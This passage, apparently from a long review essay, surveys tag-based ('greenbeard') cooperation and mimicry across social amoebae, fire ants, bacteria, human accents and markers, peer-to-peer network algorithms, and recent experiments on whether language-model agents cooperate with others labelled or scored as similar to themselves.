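Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard’ locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, took 20 strains from one site in North Carolina and mixed them in pairs on damp sand. They dyed one strain in each pair and counted its spores in about eight fruiting bodies, the stalked structures that carry the spores. If two strains mix freely, every fruiting body contains roughly equal numbers of both, and if they separate completely, each contains only one strain. The researchers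 converted the variation between fruiting bodies into a segregation score from 0 to 100 per cent. In 167 of 207 mixtures the score was at least 18 per cent, the threshold they had set using strains mixed with themselves.

Genetic distance across the whole genome had almost no correlation with segregation between strains (r = 0.09). Gruenheit and colleagues then checked 6,532 variable genes one by one. The two Tgr genes correlated with segregation more strongly than any others, and they also had the most versions among the candidate genes, 18 each in 20 strains. Differences in the two genes together correlated with segregation at r = 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between mixtures.

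The researchers also used bacteria to produce both proteins from four of the strains, and measured how well the proteins bound to each other. The more weakly two strains' proteins bound, the more the strains separated, with a correlation of −0.98 over six pairings, a small sample for so high a figure. The two least compatible strains were NC34.2 and NC96.1, and a third strain, NC71.1, was more compatible with both of them than a fourth, NC52.3, was. If compatibility were a single scale, a strain closer to one end would be further from the other. The Tgr proteins therefore vary along more than one dimension.

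Mixing with an incompatible strain can reduce how far cells travel as a slug, the crawling group they form before making a stalk. Gruenheit and colleagues could force incompatible strains together on agar, a laboratory jelly on which strains largely stop separating. Mixed slugs from five pairs that separate strongly on soil travelled less far than the average for the two strains' own slugs. Five pairs that were more compatible did not show this loss.

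These results explain why strains might avoid each other, but they don't show whether a shared tag leads one cell to help another. The strains also differed in many other genes. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, avoided this problem by altering only the Tgr genes of a single laboratory strain, AX4. In their account, TgrC1 is the signal and TgrB1 is the receptor that detects it and triggers the help.

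One experiment first used a mutant receptor that stays active even without a signal. When mutant and ordinary cells were mixed equally, the mutants gathered in the parts of the body that become stalk, and the ordinary cells produced about 24 per cent more spores than in a pure culture. Another mutation of this kind raised the ordinary cells' output by about 33 per cent. But the mutants' spore production did not fall significantly, so the experiment showed the benefit of helping more clearly than its cost.

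The researchers then disabled tgrB1, the gene for the receptor that triggers helping. This produced mimics derived from cooperating cells. They still displayed the signal, so partners with a matching receptor accepted them. On their own they produced fewer than 200,000 spores, an efficiency of less than 3 per cent. Mixed equally with ordinary cells, they produced 1.4 million spores and mostly stayed out of the stalk, while the ordinary cells' output fell by 24 per cent.

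To test whether these mimics depend on a matching tag, the researchers gave some cells the Tgr genes of QS31, a strain incompatible with AX4. The mimics benefited only from helpers with the same tag type.

| Signal on the mimic | Type of the helpers | Did the mimic exploit them? |
|---|---|---|
| AX4 | AX4 | Yes |
| QS31 | AX4 | No |
| AX4 | QS31 | No |
| QS31 | QS31 | Yes |
| None | AX4 | No |

Despite their sevenfold gain, the mimics never produced more than half of the spores in an equal mixture with ordinary cells. Mixed in equal numbers with the permanently active mutants, they produced 1.4 million spores to their partners' 3.1 million, or 31 per cent of the total. At these proportions, a mimic does far better among helpers than alone, but no better than the helpers themselves, so it cannot replace them.

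The mimics do badly because an amoeba needs TgrB1 for its own development, and signals from ordinary neighbours only partly make up for its absence. Unlike in the simulations, the mutation that stops a cell from helping also harms that cell.

Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, found the same kind of link in another amoeba gene, dimA. Cells without it ignore a chemical that turns cells into stalk, which ought to let them cheat. But they also form fewer spores in mixtures. Pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits, can therefore protect cooperation even where the gene produces no tag.

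Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues report that the mutations they studied do not occur in the wild strains sequenced so far. They suggest that natural selection removes disabled receptors whenever mutant cells have to develop on their own. This fits the laboratory counts, although nobody observed this selection in soil.

Mimics might get around this protection in two ways. Mutations in other genes can partly replace the missing Tgr signals, so a mimic with such a mutation might form spores alone and also exploit others, but the experiments did not include this double mutant. An amoeba could also acquire a second tag. Strains with two different sets of Tgr genes cooperate with both types, so a foreign signal does not exclude a cell that also has a matching one.

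### Ants that kill queens without the gene

The red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, has a harming green beard. Workers with the b version of the gene Gp-9 kill egg-laying queens that don't carry b. Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross described this in 1998. Smukalla and colleagues point out that the "gene" is probably several linked genes, which would make it close to Hamilton's supergene.

Keller and Ross found that workers apparently tell the queens apart by a smell that can rub off, so a queen without b might pick it up and pass as a carrier. Ordinary contact in the nest evidently doesn't disguise her well enough, since workers still kill queens without b. The tag therefore still distinguishes carriers in living colonies, but this is weaker evidence of resistance to imitation than the amoeba experiments, in which researchers built a mimic and measured how well it did.

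### Bacteria that keep the receptor and stop paying

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases pyoverdine, a molecule that captures scarce iron, and any neighbouring cell with the right receptor can then take up the iron. The species has three main types of pyoverdine, each with its own receptor, so the type works as a tag. A cell only has to stop making pyoverdine and keep its receptor to become a mimic.

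Such mimics appear quickly. Stilwell, Lowe and Buckling (2018), in *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, grew two strains, PA01 and 59.20, in low-iron broth and moved them to fresh broth every two days. Within 10 to 20 transfers, each strain had produced a mutant that no longer made pyoverdine. Like the amoeba mimics, these mutants grew worse than the producers when kept alone, but unlike the amoeba mimics, they outcompeted the producers in mixtures.

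Stilwell and colleagues used the mutants to test the theory that mimics keep tags diverse, since a rare tag has few mimics. The theory's first predictions held. Mimics eliminated the producer they came from in all 12 cultures, but they died out in 11 of 12 cultures with the other strain's producer. When both producers grew in broth with the mimic of only one, the producer without a mimic took over every time.

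The results of the full test did not match the theory's predictions. When both producers and both mimics grew in well-mixed broth, the mimics outcompeted the producers but did not affect how evenly the two strains were represented. On soft agar, which limits how far cells and pyoverdine spread, PA01 gained ground from a starting share of 1 per cent with or without mimics, while 59.20 became undetectable. PA01 also dominated during six weeks of competition in compost. It was the stronger competitor, and its mimics did not harm it enough to offset that advantage.

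The experiment tested only two tags, and every container in the four-way contests started with all the mimics. In the theory, patches differ by chance in which mimics they contain, and cells migrate between them. Stilwell and colleagues doubt that a lack of spatial structure explains their result, because pyoverdine production survived in undisturbed compost, so the compost must have had some. But spatial structure can protect producers without creating patches that contain different mimics. In a 2016 experiment by Inglis and colleagues with similar strains, diversity persisted even in well-mixed broth, where the mimic beat its own producer, a second producer beat the mimic, and the first producer beat the second.

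Outsiders can copy this tag as well. Some bacteria that make one type of pyoverdine have an additional receptor for another, so they can use iron collected by pyoverdine they didn't make. It is unclear why not all strains do this. Stilwell and colleagues suggest that the risk of poisoning may limit it, because an extra receptor gives certain bacterial toxins another way into the cell. For a copier, that risk would work like the extra cost k of displaying a tag.

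### Accents and languages

Few people can change their accent as quickly as they can change a badge or a hat. In a 1995 study, James Flege, Murray Munro and Ian MacKay asked listeners in Ontario to rate the English of 240 Italian speakers who had started learning it in Canada between the ages of 2 and 23 and had lived there for 32 years on average. The later they had started, the stronger their accents were, and many who had started well before adolescence still had a noticeable one. Acquiring a local accent can therefore take an outsider far more than a few lessons.

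Listeners also notice imitations, though not reliably. Jonathan Goodman and colleagues reported in 2024 that people in Britain and Ireland could tell real regional accents from imitated ones in short recordings a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Listeners did better with their own accent, especially those in places such as Belfast and Glasgow.

Even this modest accuracy could protect cooperation when helpers give up little. Suppose that half the people in a region are local helpers, half are imitators who never give, and everyone judges real and false accents correctly 60 per cent of the time. Helpers give to anyone who sounds genuine. With b = 1, an imitator receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 per encounter. A helper receives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and gives in half of its encounters. After subtracting what it gives up, the helper is left with 0.25 if c = 0.1,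 which is more than the imitator gets, but only 0.15 if c = 0.3, which is less.

Some adults do acquire a convincing accent. In 1997, Theo Bongaerts and colleagues reported that judges rated some highly successful Dutch learners of English as native speakers. Such learners are rare, but any one of them could use the accent to deceive people. Listeners also can't use accent to tell selfish locals from cooperative ones, since both grew up with it.

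There is evidence that people prefer those who sound like them. Katherine Kinzler and colleagues showed white five-year-olds in the United States pictures of other children and asked whom they would like as a friend. The five-year-olds usually chose white children when they heard no voices, but they preferred a black child with a native accent to a white child with a foreign one. Choosing a friend from a picture requires no sacrifice, so the result is only weak evidence about whether people would make sacrifices to help strangers who share their accent.

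Lindenfors (2013), in *The green beards of language*, makes a stronger claim about whole languages. Lindenfors separates the content of a message from the language that carries it and from the ability to use language at all. People can lie in Swedish or pretend not to understand it, but they cannot hold a conversation in Swedish without knowing the language. Since using a language is itself the cooperation, Lindenfors argues, the trait and its signal are the same thing, so false green beards are impossible.

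The argument works because it counts making oneself understood as cooperation, and two people speaking Swedish to each other cannot fake that. But the benefit in the donation game might be food or money, which a fluent speaker can accept without giving anything back. Lindenfors concedes that a shared language is no sign of trustworthiness in other matters. As a tag for help that requires a sacrifice, a language resembles an accent, since it excludes strangers who have not learned it but not dishonest neighbours.

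### When a false marker harms its bearer

Mimics undermine markers that direct altruism, so Richard McElreath, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed a different role for human tags in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (2003). They modelled markers that help people find partners with the same conventions, which might be customs about marriage payments or sharing out a catch. Their model is a coordination game, like Robson's example.

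Suppose half the people in a region follow convention A and half follow B. Ninety per cent of A's followers wear red, and 90 per cent of B's wear blue. People choose partners who wear their own colour, and each earns 1 if both follow the same convention and nothing otherwise. A follower of A earns 0.9 on average in red, but would earn only 0.1 in blue because most partners would follow B.

In a donation game with the same proportions, 90 per cent of those in red help others in red, and 10 per cent of those in blue help others in blue. A person who never helps would be helped 10 per cent of the time in blue and 90 per cent of the time in red, and so would gain by wearing red as a false marker.

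| Game | Payoff with the honest colour | Payoff with the false colour |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, for a follower of A | 0.9 (red) | 0.1 (blue) |
| Donation, for someone who never helps | 0.1 (blue) | 0.9 (red) |

A small chance difference can grow into a link between colour and convention. If 55 per cent of A's followers happen to wear red and 55 per cent of B's wear blue, A's followers earn 0.55 in red and 0.45 in blue. People tend to copy those who do well, so red becomes more common among A's followers and blue among B's, which further increases the advantage of wearing the usual colour. In McElreath, Boyd and Richerson's model, migration between groups weakens this link, as does learning a marker from one person and a convention from another, which separates the two much as recombination separates genes. Markers come to distinguish the groups if coordination matters enough to overcome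 this mixing.

In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Charles Efferson, Rafael Lalive and Ernst Fehr, volunteers played a coordination game while carrying one of two shapes that initially meant nothing. Where the shapes came to predict behaviour, players began to prefer partners with their own shape.

An outsider who learns both the marker and the convention has joined the group rather than imitated it, and both the outsider and their partners do well. The protection ends when the convention itself requires costly giving, such as paying into a common fund. Someone who wears the marker and knows the rules but does not pay then gains just as a mimic does in the donation game.

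### What stands in the way of imitation

The cases differ in what hinders a mimic. Something that hinders a helper's own offspring may not hinder an outsider, and vice versa.

| Main obstacle | Cases | A helper's child that stops helping | An outsider that acquires the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and helping share a mechanism | csaA, FLO1, gsf2, Tgr | Loses the grip that brings protection, or develops poorly | Becomes a helper if it acquires the whole gene, as *S. paradoxus* did |
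| Tag is hard to copy | Accent, language | Faces no obstacle | Needs an early start or years of practice |
| False tag brings no gain | Markers of shared conventions | Gains nothing by breaking the convention | Does badly unless it also learns the convention |
| None that is reliable | Pyoverdine | Spreads in mixed cultures and eliminates its own producer | Needs another receptor, which may admit toxins |

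Of the obstacles in the table, only the shared mechanism protects costly help from a helper's own descendants, which might otherwise keep the tag and stop helping. Even then, a mutation in another gene, such as fbxA, can remove some of the help and leave the tag intact. If the fire ant gene is really several linked genes, it has only the weaker protection of linkage, and b-carrying workers that left the killing to others might still spread if they arose.

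## How can designed agents limit mimics?

The designer of a software population chooses the rules its agents follow, so the simplest defence against mimics is to admit only programs that always help. This is not possible in an open network, which anyone can join with their own software. Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers (the nodes) supply each other with files or services without a central server, are usually open. On Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, most users shared no files. BitTorrent, a later system, uses a kind of tit-for-tat during a download, but it relies on users' goodwill to keep sharing the file afterwards.

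Nodes in a large network often deal with strangers. Hadzibeganovic, Cui and Wu (2022) describe tags as particularly useful in large decentralised networks because agents that use them need little computation and no memory of earlier encounters.

### Abandoning a group that free riders have overrun

In *From Selfish Nodes to Cooperative Networks*, Hales treated a node's list of links as its tag. A node deals only with its neighbours, so it joins another node's group by copying that node's links. The algorithm, SLAC, repeats the following cycle.

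1. Every node picks one of its neighbours, of which it has at most 20, and they play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.
2. The simulation draws random pairs of nodes from the whole network and compares their average payoffs. The lower scorer drops all its links, copies the other's links and strategy, and adds a link to the other node. Chance settles ties.
3. A node that has just copied another switches strategy with probability 0.001. With probability 0.01, it replaces all its links with a single link to a random node.

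Every node began as a defector. Networks of 4,000 to 20,000 nodes reached 99 per cent cooperators within a few hundred cycles, and larger networks did not take longer. Runs with more than 100,000 nodes gave the same result.

Free riders do not take over because a defector earns less as others copy it. A defector earns 1.9 from a cooperator, two cooperators earn 1 each, and players earn almost nothing from the other outcomes. If a share x of its neighbours cooperate, a defector earns about 1.9x, while a cooperator in a fully cooperative group earns 1. The defector is therefore ahead only while x is above 1/1.9, or 53 per cent. Nodes that copy the defector join its group and defect too, so x falls. The group's members then earn less than nodes in more cooperative groups, and they leave by copying those nodes' links.

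This defence works the same way against a member that stops cooperating (a mimic by descent) and an outsider that copies the group's links (a mimic by copying). A node needs no record of what any partner did, only the score, links and strategy of one random node per comparison. Hales and Edmonds (2005), in *Applying a socially inspired technique (tags) to improve cooperation in P2P networks*, stress that the method does not need explicit reciprocity, reputation or trust.

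But the test was easier on cooperators than the donation game, because a cooperator that met a defector earned the same as a defector that met another defector. Hales reports that adding a small amount to the payoff for mutual defection made no significant difference. In a donation game with b = 1.9 and c = 0.9, the temptation and reward payoffs would be the same as in his game, but the exploited cooperator would lose 0.9.

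Hales also tried a simulated file search. Each node could process 100 queries per period and chose how to divide this capacity between sending its own queries and answering those of others. It had a 40 per cent chance of being able to answer any query itself, and otherwise passed the query on to its neighbours. Hales measured a node's success by the number of answers it received, so nodes had an incentive to send more queries. In static networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with random settings, nodes sent about 49 queries each and received 20 answers. With SLAC, selfishness rose for a few cycles and then declined, and nodes received more than 30 answers each while sending fewer queries. Results varied more from run to run in small networks.

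### Free riders that do not follow the algorithm

In these simulations, even a selfish node switched to cooperating when it saw a cooperator doing better. Hales had not tested nodes that stay selfish whatever happens. He expected the network to tolerate some of them but thought that large numbers might do serious damage. The worst case he foresaw was a node that keeps looking for high-scoring neighbourhoods, exploits one and moves on. Such a mimic could keep earning more than the 1 per round earned by cooperators in an intact group if it always left before x fell below 53 per cent. Some early results also suggested that the network tends to split into separate components, which could hinder searches that have to reach distant nodes.

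A mimic can also lie during the comparison. *Greedy Cheating Liars and the Fools who Believe Them* (Babaoglu, Arteconi and Hales, 2007) tested nodes that lie to increase their own payoff and "nihilist" nodes that try to destroy cooperation. The network maintained reasonable cooperation with a limited number of nihilists, and a certain percentage of greedy liars improved some measures of performance. One possible reason is that when a defector claims to be a successful cooperator, other nodes copy the claimed strategy and begin to cooperate, although they also become new neighbours for the liar to exploit.

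*Friends for Free*, which describes SLACER, a successor to SLAC, concedes that assuming that nodes report honestly might look like assuming the trust that the algorithm is supposed to create. It suggests asking a node's neighbours to verify its reports. That would bring back some of the monitoring that SLAC was designed to avoid, and neighbours that cooperate with a lying node could confirm its false reports.

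### Judging the neighbourhood

Nathan Griffiths considered networks in which nodes cannot change their links. *Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation* (Griffiths, 2008) kept the tags and tolerances of the 2001 simulation but let agents watch their neighbours. Image scoring is a simple form of reputation in which an agent's public score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. Since a cheater could lie about its own public score, Griffiths had each agent keep a short record of what it had seen instead.

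An agent records +1 when it sees a neighbour donate and −1 when it sees one refuse, and averages these values for each neighbour. It counts negative averages as zero, takes the mean over all its neighbours and raises its tolerance by that proportion. For example, if half its neighbours always donate and half never do, the mean is 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.02 becomes 0.03. At the standard setting, tolerance can no more than double.

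Griffiths then made some of the agents permanent cheaters that accepted donations and never gave. The network had 100 agents with 49 neighbours each, b was 1, c was 0.1, and there were three pairings per generation. The last two columns of the table give the donation rate divided by the share of agents that are not cheaters, to show how often those agents gave when they had the chance.

| Cheaters (%) | Donation rate, tags only (%) | Donation rate, tags and observation (%) | Non-cheaters' own rate, tags only (%) | Non-cheaters' own rate, tags and observation (%) |
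|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 95 | 62 | 95 |
| 5 | 18 | 69 | 19 | 73 |
| 10 | 16 | 61 | 18 | 68 |
| 20 | 17 | 41 | 21 | 51 |
| 50 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 54 |

With tags alone, cooperation collapses at 5 per cent cheaters, the smallest share tested. With observation it declines more gradually, and the donation rate falls below half between 10 and 20 per cent cheaters.

The last two columns assume that the share of cheaters stayed constant. Griffiths writes that a cheater's offspring also cheat, but if cheaters had been free to multiply, they would probably have taken over, as strong cheaters did in Shutters and Hales's simulations. Instead, the donation rate stayed well above zero for thousands of generations, even when half the agents cheated. The experiment therefore seems to test how well the other agents cooperate around a fixed share of mimics, which is easier than stopping mimics from spreading.

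Under this method, a donor's tolerance depends on how its neighbours in general behave, so a cheater with a suitable tag receives the same help as a helper with that tag. This applies to both mimics by descent and mimics by copying, and both do best in a generous neighbourhood. Griffiths chose this rule because an agent in a large network often has no information about a particular partner. He acknowledges that ordinary reputation would probably work better where such information exists.

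It is less clear why raising tolerance should help, since high tolerance made clusters easier to invade in the 2001 simulation. Perhaps an agent that inherits a low tolerance gains less from it because the agent now gives more when its neighbours are generous, though Griffiths does not test this.

Cooperation improved as agents observed more. With 10 per cent cheaters, the donation rate rose from 60 per cent at three pairings per generation to 82 per cent at 20. It also rose with neighbourhood size, from 38 per cent when an agent's neighbours made up 5 per cent of the network to 40 per cent when they made up 20 per cent and 85 per cent when everyone was a neighbour. Tags alone gave about 15 per cent in the smallest neighbourhoods. Griffiths considers neighbourhoods of more than 40 to 50 per cent of the network unrealistic for peer-to-peer systems, so donation rates near 40 per cent are a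 better guide to what the method could achieve in practice.

All these runs used a mutation rate of 0.01, a tenth of the original. At the original rate, Griffiths found much less donation than Riolo and colleagues had, and did not determine why. A likely cause is that he allowed tolerance to fall to minus one millionth, the same change that had made cooperation collapse in Roberts and Sherratt's work.

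### Dropping bad neighbours

A 2010 extension of this method combines judging the neighbourhood with rewiring. It addresses two weaknesses of the earlier peer-to-peer work, which did not withstand cheaters and assumed a node could replace all its links at once.

Rewiring can reduce what a mimic receives by cutting its links to donors. Suppose a fifth of the agents in a network are mimics, and one agent has 20 links, four of them to mimics. Each generation, it replaces its two least generous neighbours with two random agents, and it always identifies mimics correctly. It would have about 2.4 mimic neighbours after one generation, 0.8 after two and 0.4 from then on. Changing a tenth of its links each generation would therefore be enough to reduce mimics from 20 to 2 per cent of its neighbours.

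Designed agents can drop their links to neighbours that don't cooperate. This requires information about individual neighbours, and it works against mimics by descent as well as mimics by copying. But a mimic that loses a link can look for another, and each new neighbour has to discover that it doesn't cooperate. The mimic can profit as long as it finds new neighbours faster than the old ones drop it.

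### Tags with partial reputation

In Masuda and Ohtsuki's *Tag-based indirect reciprocity by incomplete social information* (2006), agents carry tags and can sometimes see each other's strategies. If strategies are never visible, nobody can police defection, and defecting is best. If they are always visible, cooperating is best. If they are visible only some of the time, agents that help only others with similar tags are most likely to prevail.

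A small calculation, which is not part of their model, shows what the tag adds. Suppose that a share f of a tag's bearers are helpers and the rest are mimics. A helper gives to every bearer except those it recognises as mimics, and it recognises a mimic with probability q. The average payoffs among bearers are

helper: bf − c[1 − q(1 − f)]

mimic: bf(1 − q).

Helpers do better if

q > c/[bf + c(1 − f)].

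| Helpers among bearers (f) | Recognition needed, b = 1 and c = 0.1 | Recognition needed, b = 1 and c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 32% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 10% | 53% | 81% |
| 1% | 92% | 98% |

When most bearers help, recognising one mimic in nine is enough at the lower cost. Once mimics are common, helpers need almost perfect information, because a recognised mimic then loses few donations.

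If helpers make up 1 per cent of a population and nobody can see tags, the bottom row applies. If the helpers share a rare tag that few mimics have, f may be 90 per cent among its bearers, and the top row applies. The tag therefore lets a small group of helpers manage with poor information. This advantage disappears if outsiders can copy the tag easily, because every mimic that adopts it lowers f.

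Recognition exposes both kinds of mimic because it depends on what an agent does. A mimic can still gain by cheating where nobody is watching. It can also gain by taking a new identity, if the network allows this, because a stranger with the right tag is trusted at first.

### Records that mislead

The calculation assumes that nobody mistakes a helper for a mimic. With image scoring, a helper who refuses a mimic can easily be mistaken for one, because an observer who only counts refusals lowers the helper's score, and others may then refuse the helper. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work found that image scoring does not keep cooperation stable when agents sometimes make errors, such as failing to give when they meant to. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules for assigning reputations under which cooperation can evolve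 despite errors.

Griffiths's method has the same problem with misread refusals. A loyal helper that refuses partners with unfamiliar tags earns −1 each time, just as a cheater does. The record can only raise tolerance, so others may lose some extra help because of a mistaken judgement, but they still get the help they would have received from tags alone.

### Tags with memory

Agents can also rely on their own experience. In *Benefits of memory for the evolution of tag-based cooperation in structured populations* (Hadzibeganovic, Lima and Stauffer, 2014), agents on a large network remember past interactions, carry inherited traits that others can see, and treat similar and dissimilar partners differently. They choose among four strategies, two of which depend on memory and similarity.

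In the standard version, cooperation depended strongly on network structure and only weakly on memory, while the reverse was true in a modified version. In earlier models without tags, cooperation declined when agents could remember a great deal, but tags prevented this decline. In much smaller populations, bursts of cooperation among agents with the same tag alternated with periods in which agents helped regardless of tag.

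Private memory needs no reports from others, so a mimic cannot evade it with false reports. But it only protects an agent against partners it has already met, so a mimic of either kind can exploit each partner at least once. In a network of 10,000 nodes where partners rarely meet again, that could be enough to sustain a mimic.

### Is it still tag-based cooperation?

These methods give up part of what made tags remarkable in 2001, when agents cooperated without memory or reputation. *Symmetry-based reciprocity* classifies models in which the tag is cooperativeness itself as indirect reciprocity based on reputation or as competitive altruism, in which agents compete to appear generous. A record of past donations is loosely a tag, but it is not arbitrary, because an agent earns it by giving.

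A practical test of whether cooperation is still tag-based is to make all tags look alike and see whether agents behave differently. If agents can see every partner's strategy, their behaviour need not change, because records alone can sustain cooperation. If they can see only some strategies, they rely on tags for the remaining partners. Agents that recognise a fifth of the mimics they meet, for example, treat the other four fifths by tag alone. Masuda and Ohtsuki's intermediate case therefore still counts as tag-based cooperation, with reputation as a check on it. So does Griffiths's method, in which a donor compares tags before every donation.

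SLAC is a less obvious case. It keeps no records of conduct, but its tags are lists of links, which, unlike badges or colours, determine whom a node can meet. Nodes cooperate or defect with whoever is linked to them, without inspecting a partner's tag to decide whether to help.

Where agents have records of each other's past behaviour, tags matter most in the first encounters with a stranger, which is also when a mimic can exploit them. Designers could stop outsiders from copying a tag by giving members a credential that outsiders cannot forge, such as a cryptographic signature. A member with a valid credential could still accept help and give nothing in return. Exposing that member requires a record of its behaviour, and such records can override labels among language-model agents too.

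## Do language-model agents favour those labelled like themselves?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly act as agents that trade, negotiate and share out work with other agents. Two such agents can be alike because they carry the same label, or because they make decisions in the same way, as copies of one model would. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues explain that only the second kind of likeness can support cooperation between two self-interested players who meet only once, because a tag need have nothing to do with an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do.

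### Tags and similar policies

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with tags. Each player submits a tag from 1 to 100 and a policy that sets a probability of cooperating with each possible opponent tag. Two cooperators earn G each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player cooperates, it earns 0 and the defector earns G + 1. This is the donation game with b = G and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff.

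In every Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone, both players always defect. Suppose G = 3 and both players show tag 57 and cooperate with anyone who shows it. Each earns 3. If one of them keeps the tag but starts to defect, it earns 4, because its opponent responds only to the tag. Cooperating only with a tag that nobody currently shows is no safer, since the opponent can gain by switching to that tag. A mimic can therefore exploit any policy that cooperates with at least one tag. Evolving populations can still cooperate by moving from one tag to the next, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model.

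Now suppose agents see how similar their policies are instead of tags. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no larger than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the perceived difference never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and earn 3.

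A player might lower its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. With the resulting gap of 0.1, its own agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time and the opponent's agent 90 per cent. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, which is less than before. Defecting more makes the agent less similar to its opponent, and the opponent responds by cooperating less. A mimic by descent cannot arise here, because an agent that stops helping also changes its signal.

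The argument requires a credible signal of similarity, which Oesterheld and colleagues suggest might come from a trusted mediator or from agents seeing that they came from the same code. An agent that could forge its similarity score could exploit cooperators, as a mimic does by copying a tag. Cooperation is also hard to learn in this setting. Neural networks that started from random settings and repeatedly adjusted to each other generally ended in mutual defection, whereas networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

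### Telling a model that it faces itself

A model's name is a label that also suggests something about how the model decides. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested what happens when a model believes it is playing against itself. In each of the 20 rounds of a public goods game, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60 per cent before they split it equally. A player who contributes one point gets 0.8 back and gives the partner 0.8, so each point is a donation with c = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

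Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play against Qwen3. In half the games, they told each model that its partner was "another AI agent". In the other half, they falsely told it that its partner was the same model. They also instructed each model to put collective welfare first, maximise its own payoff, or simply play by the rules. This gave nine pairs of instructions, and each pair of models played 100 games for every combination.

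They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, no longer asking the models to explain their reasoning or reminding them in every round whom they were playing. The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points out of ten, when models were told they faced themselves.

| Model | Both told to put the group first | Both told to be selfish | Both told to put the group first, reworded | Both told to be selfish, reworded |
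|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the original wording, a shared name raised contributions among models told to be selfish and lowered them among models told to put the group first. The largest average change was about four points. With the new wording, no change exceeded 1.3 points, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

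Some of the original effect may have come from the reminders. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning occasionally mentioned them and, in one game, included a complaint about the seventh reminder. But most of the models already contributed two or three points more or less in the first round of the original experiment, before they had seen any of their partner's contributions.

Long and Teplica also had four real copies of each model play together. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to put the group first, contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was told the others were copies, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. They suspect that a model draws conclusions from information about its own abilities, but the models seldom mentioned this in their reasoning, so the cause remains uncertain.

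A model's name could help other agents predict whether it will cooperate if models from the same company behaved alike. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in 38 games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated least, at 1.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 most, at 71.5 per cent. The company was the best predictor of cooperation, but not a stable one. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. An agent that judged a company's newer model by an older one could be badly wrong.

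### Similarity scores that mean nothing

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, then asked them to play a single prisoner's dilemma with G = 2. Without this similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Suppose that the other player makes the same choice as you with probability s, the similarity score, and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 0.5. In the donation game the condition is s > c/b, which is the assortment condition H − N > c/b with s in place of H − N.

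Six of the nine models behaved roughly in this way. They always defected at a score of 0 per cent, always cooperated at 100 per cent, and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefit of cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 reached almost full cooperation at scores of 10 to 30 per cent, as the calculation predicts.

The other three models showed little agreement about this reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent and never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

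Kundu and colleagues then told models that the score measured agreement on moral questions, personality tests or expert-level science problems. In two control conditions, they said it measured agreement between random die rolls or coin tosses, which does not predict how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others.

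Kundu and colleagues warn that a similarity score with no bearing on the other player's behaviour may work only as "a persuasive label". Such a score is a tag in the full sense for the models that accept it, because it is arbitrary but enough to attract cooperation.

Letting models judge similarity for themselves does not solve the problem. Kundu and colleagues showed each model another's answers and explanations on a difficult science test and asked how similar the two models were. The models gave high scores even though their answers often differed. When they played the prisoner's dilemma with these scores, they earned 1.62 points on average, compared with 1.02 when the score measured actual agreement between their answers. They would have earned 2 points with full cooperation and 1 with full defection.

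### Groups that split along visible labels

Labels can also change how agents work together when nobody has a reason to favour anyone. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, a common task. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader by a majority of at least three quarters. In another, they had to agree, vote by vote, on whom to remove from the group. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group won or lost as a whole, and no agent gained from supporting its own family.

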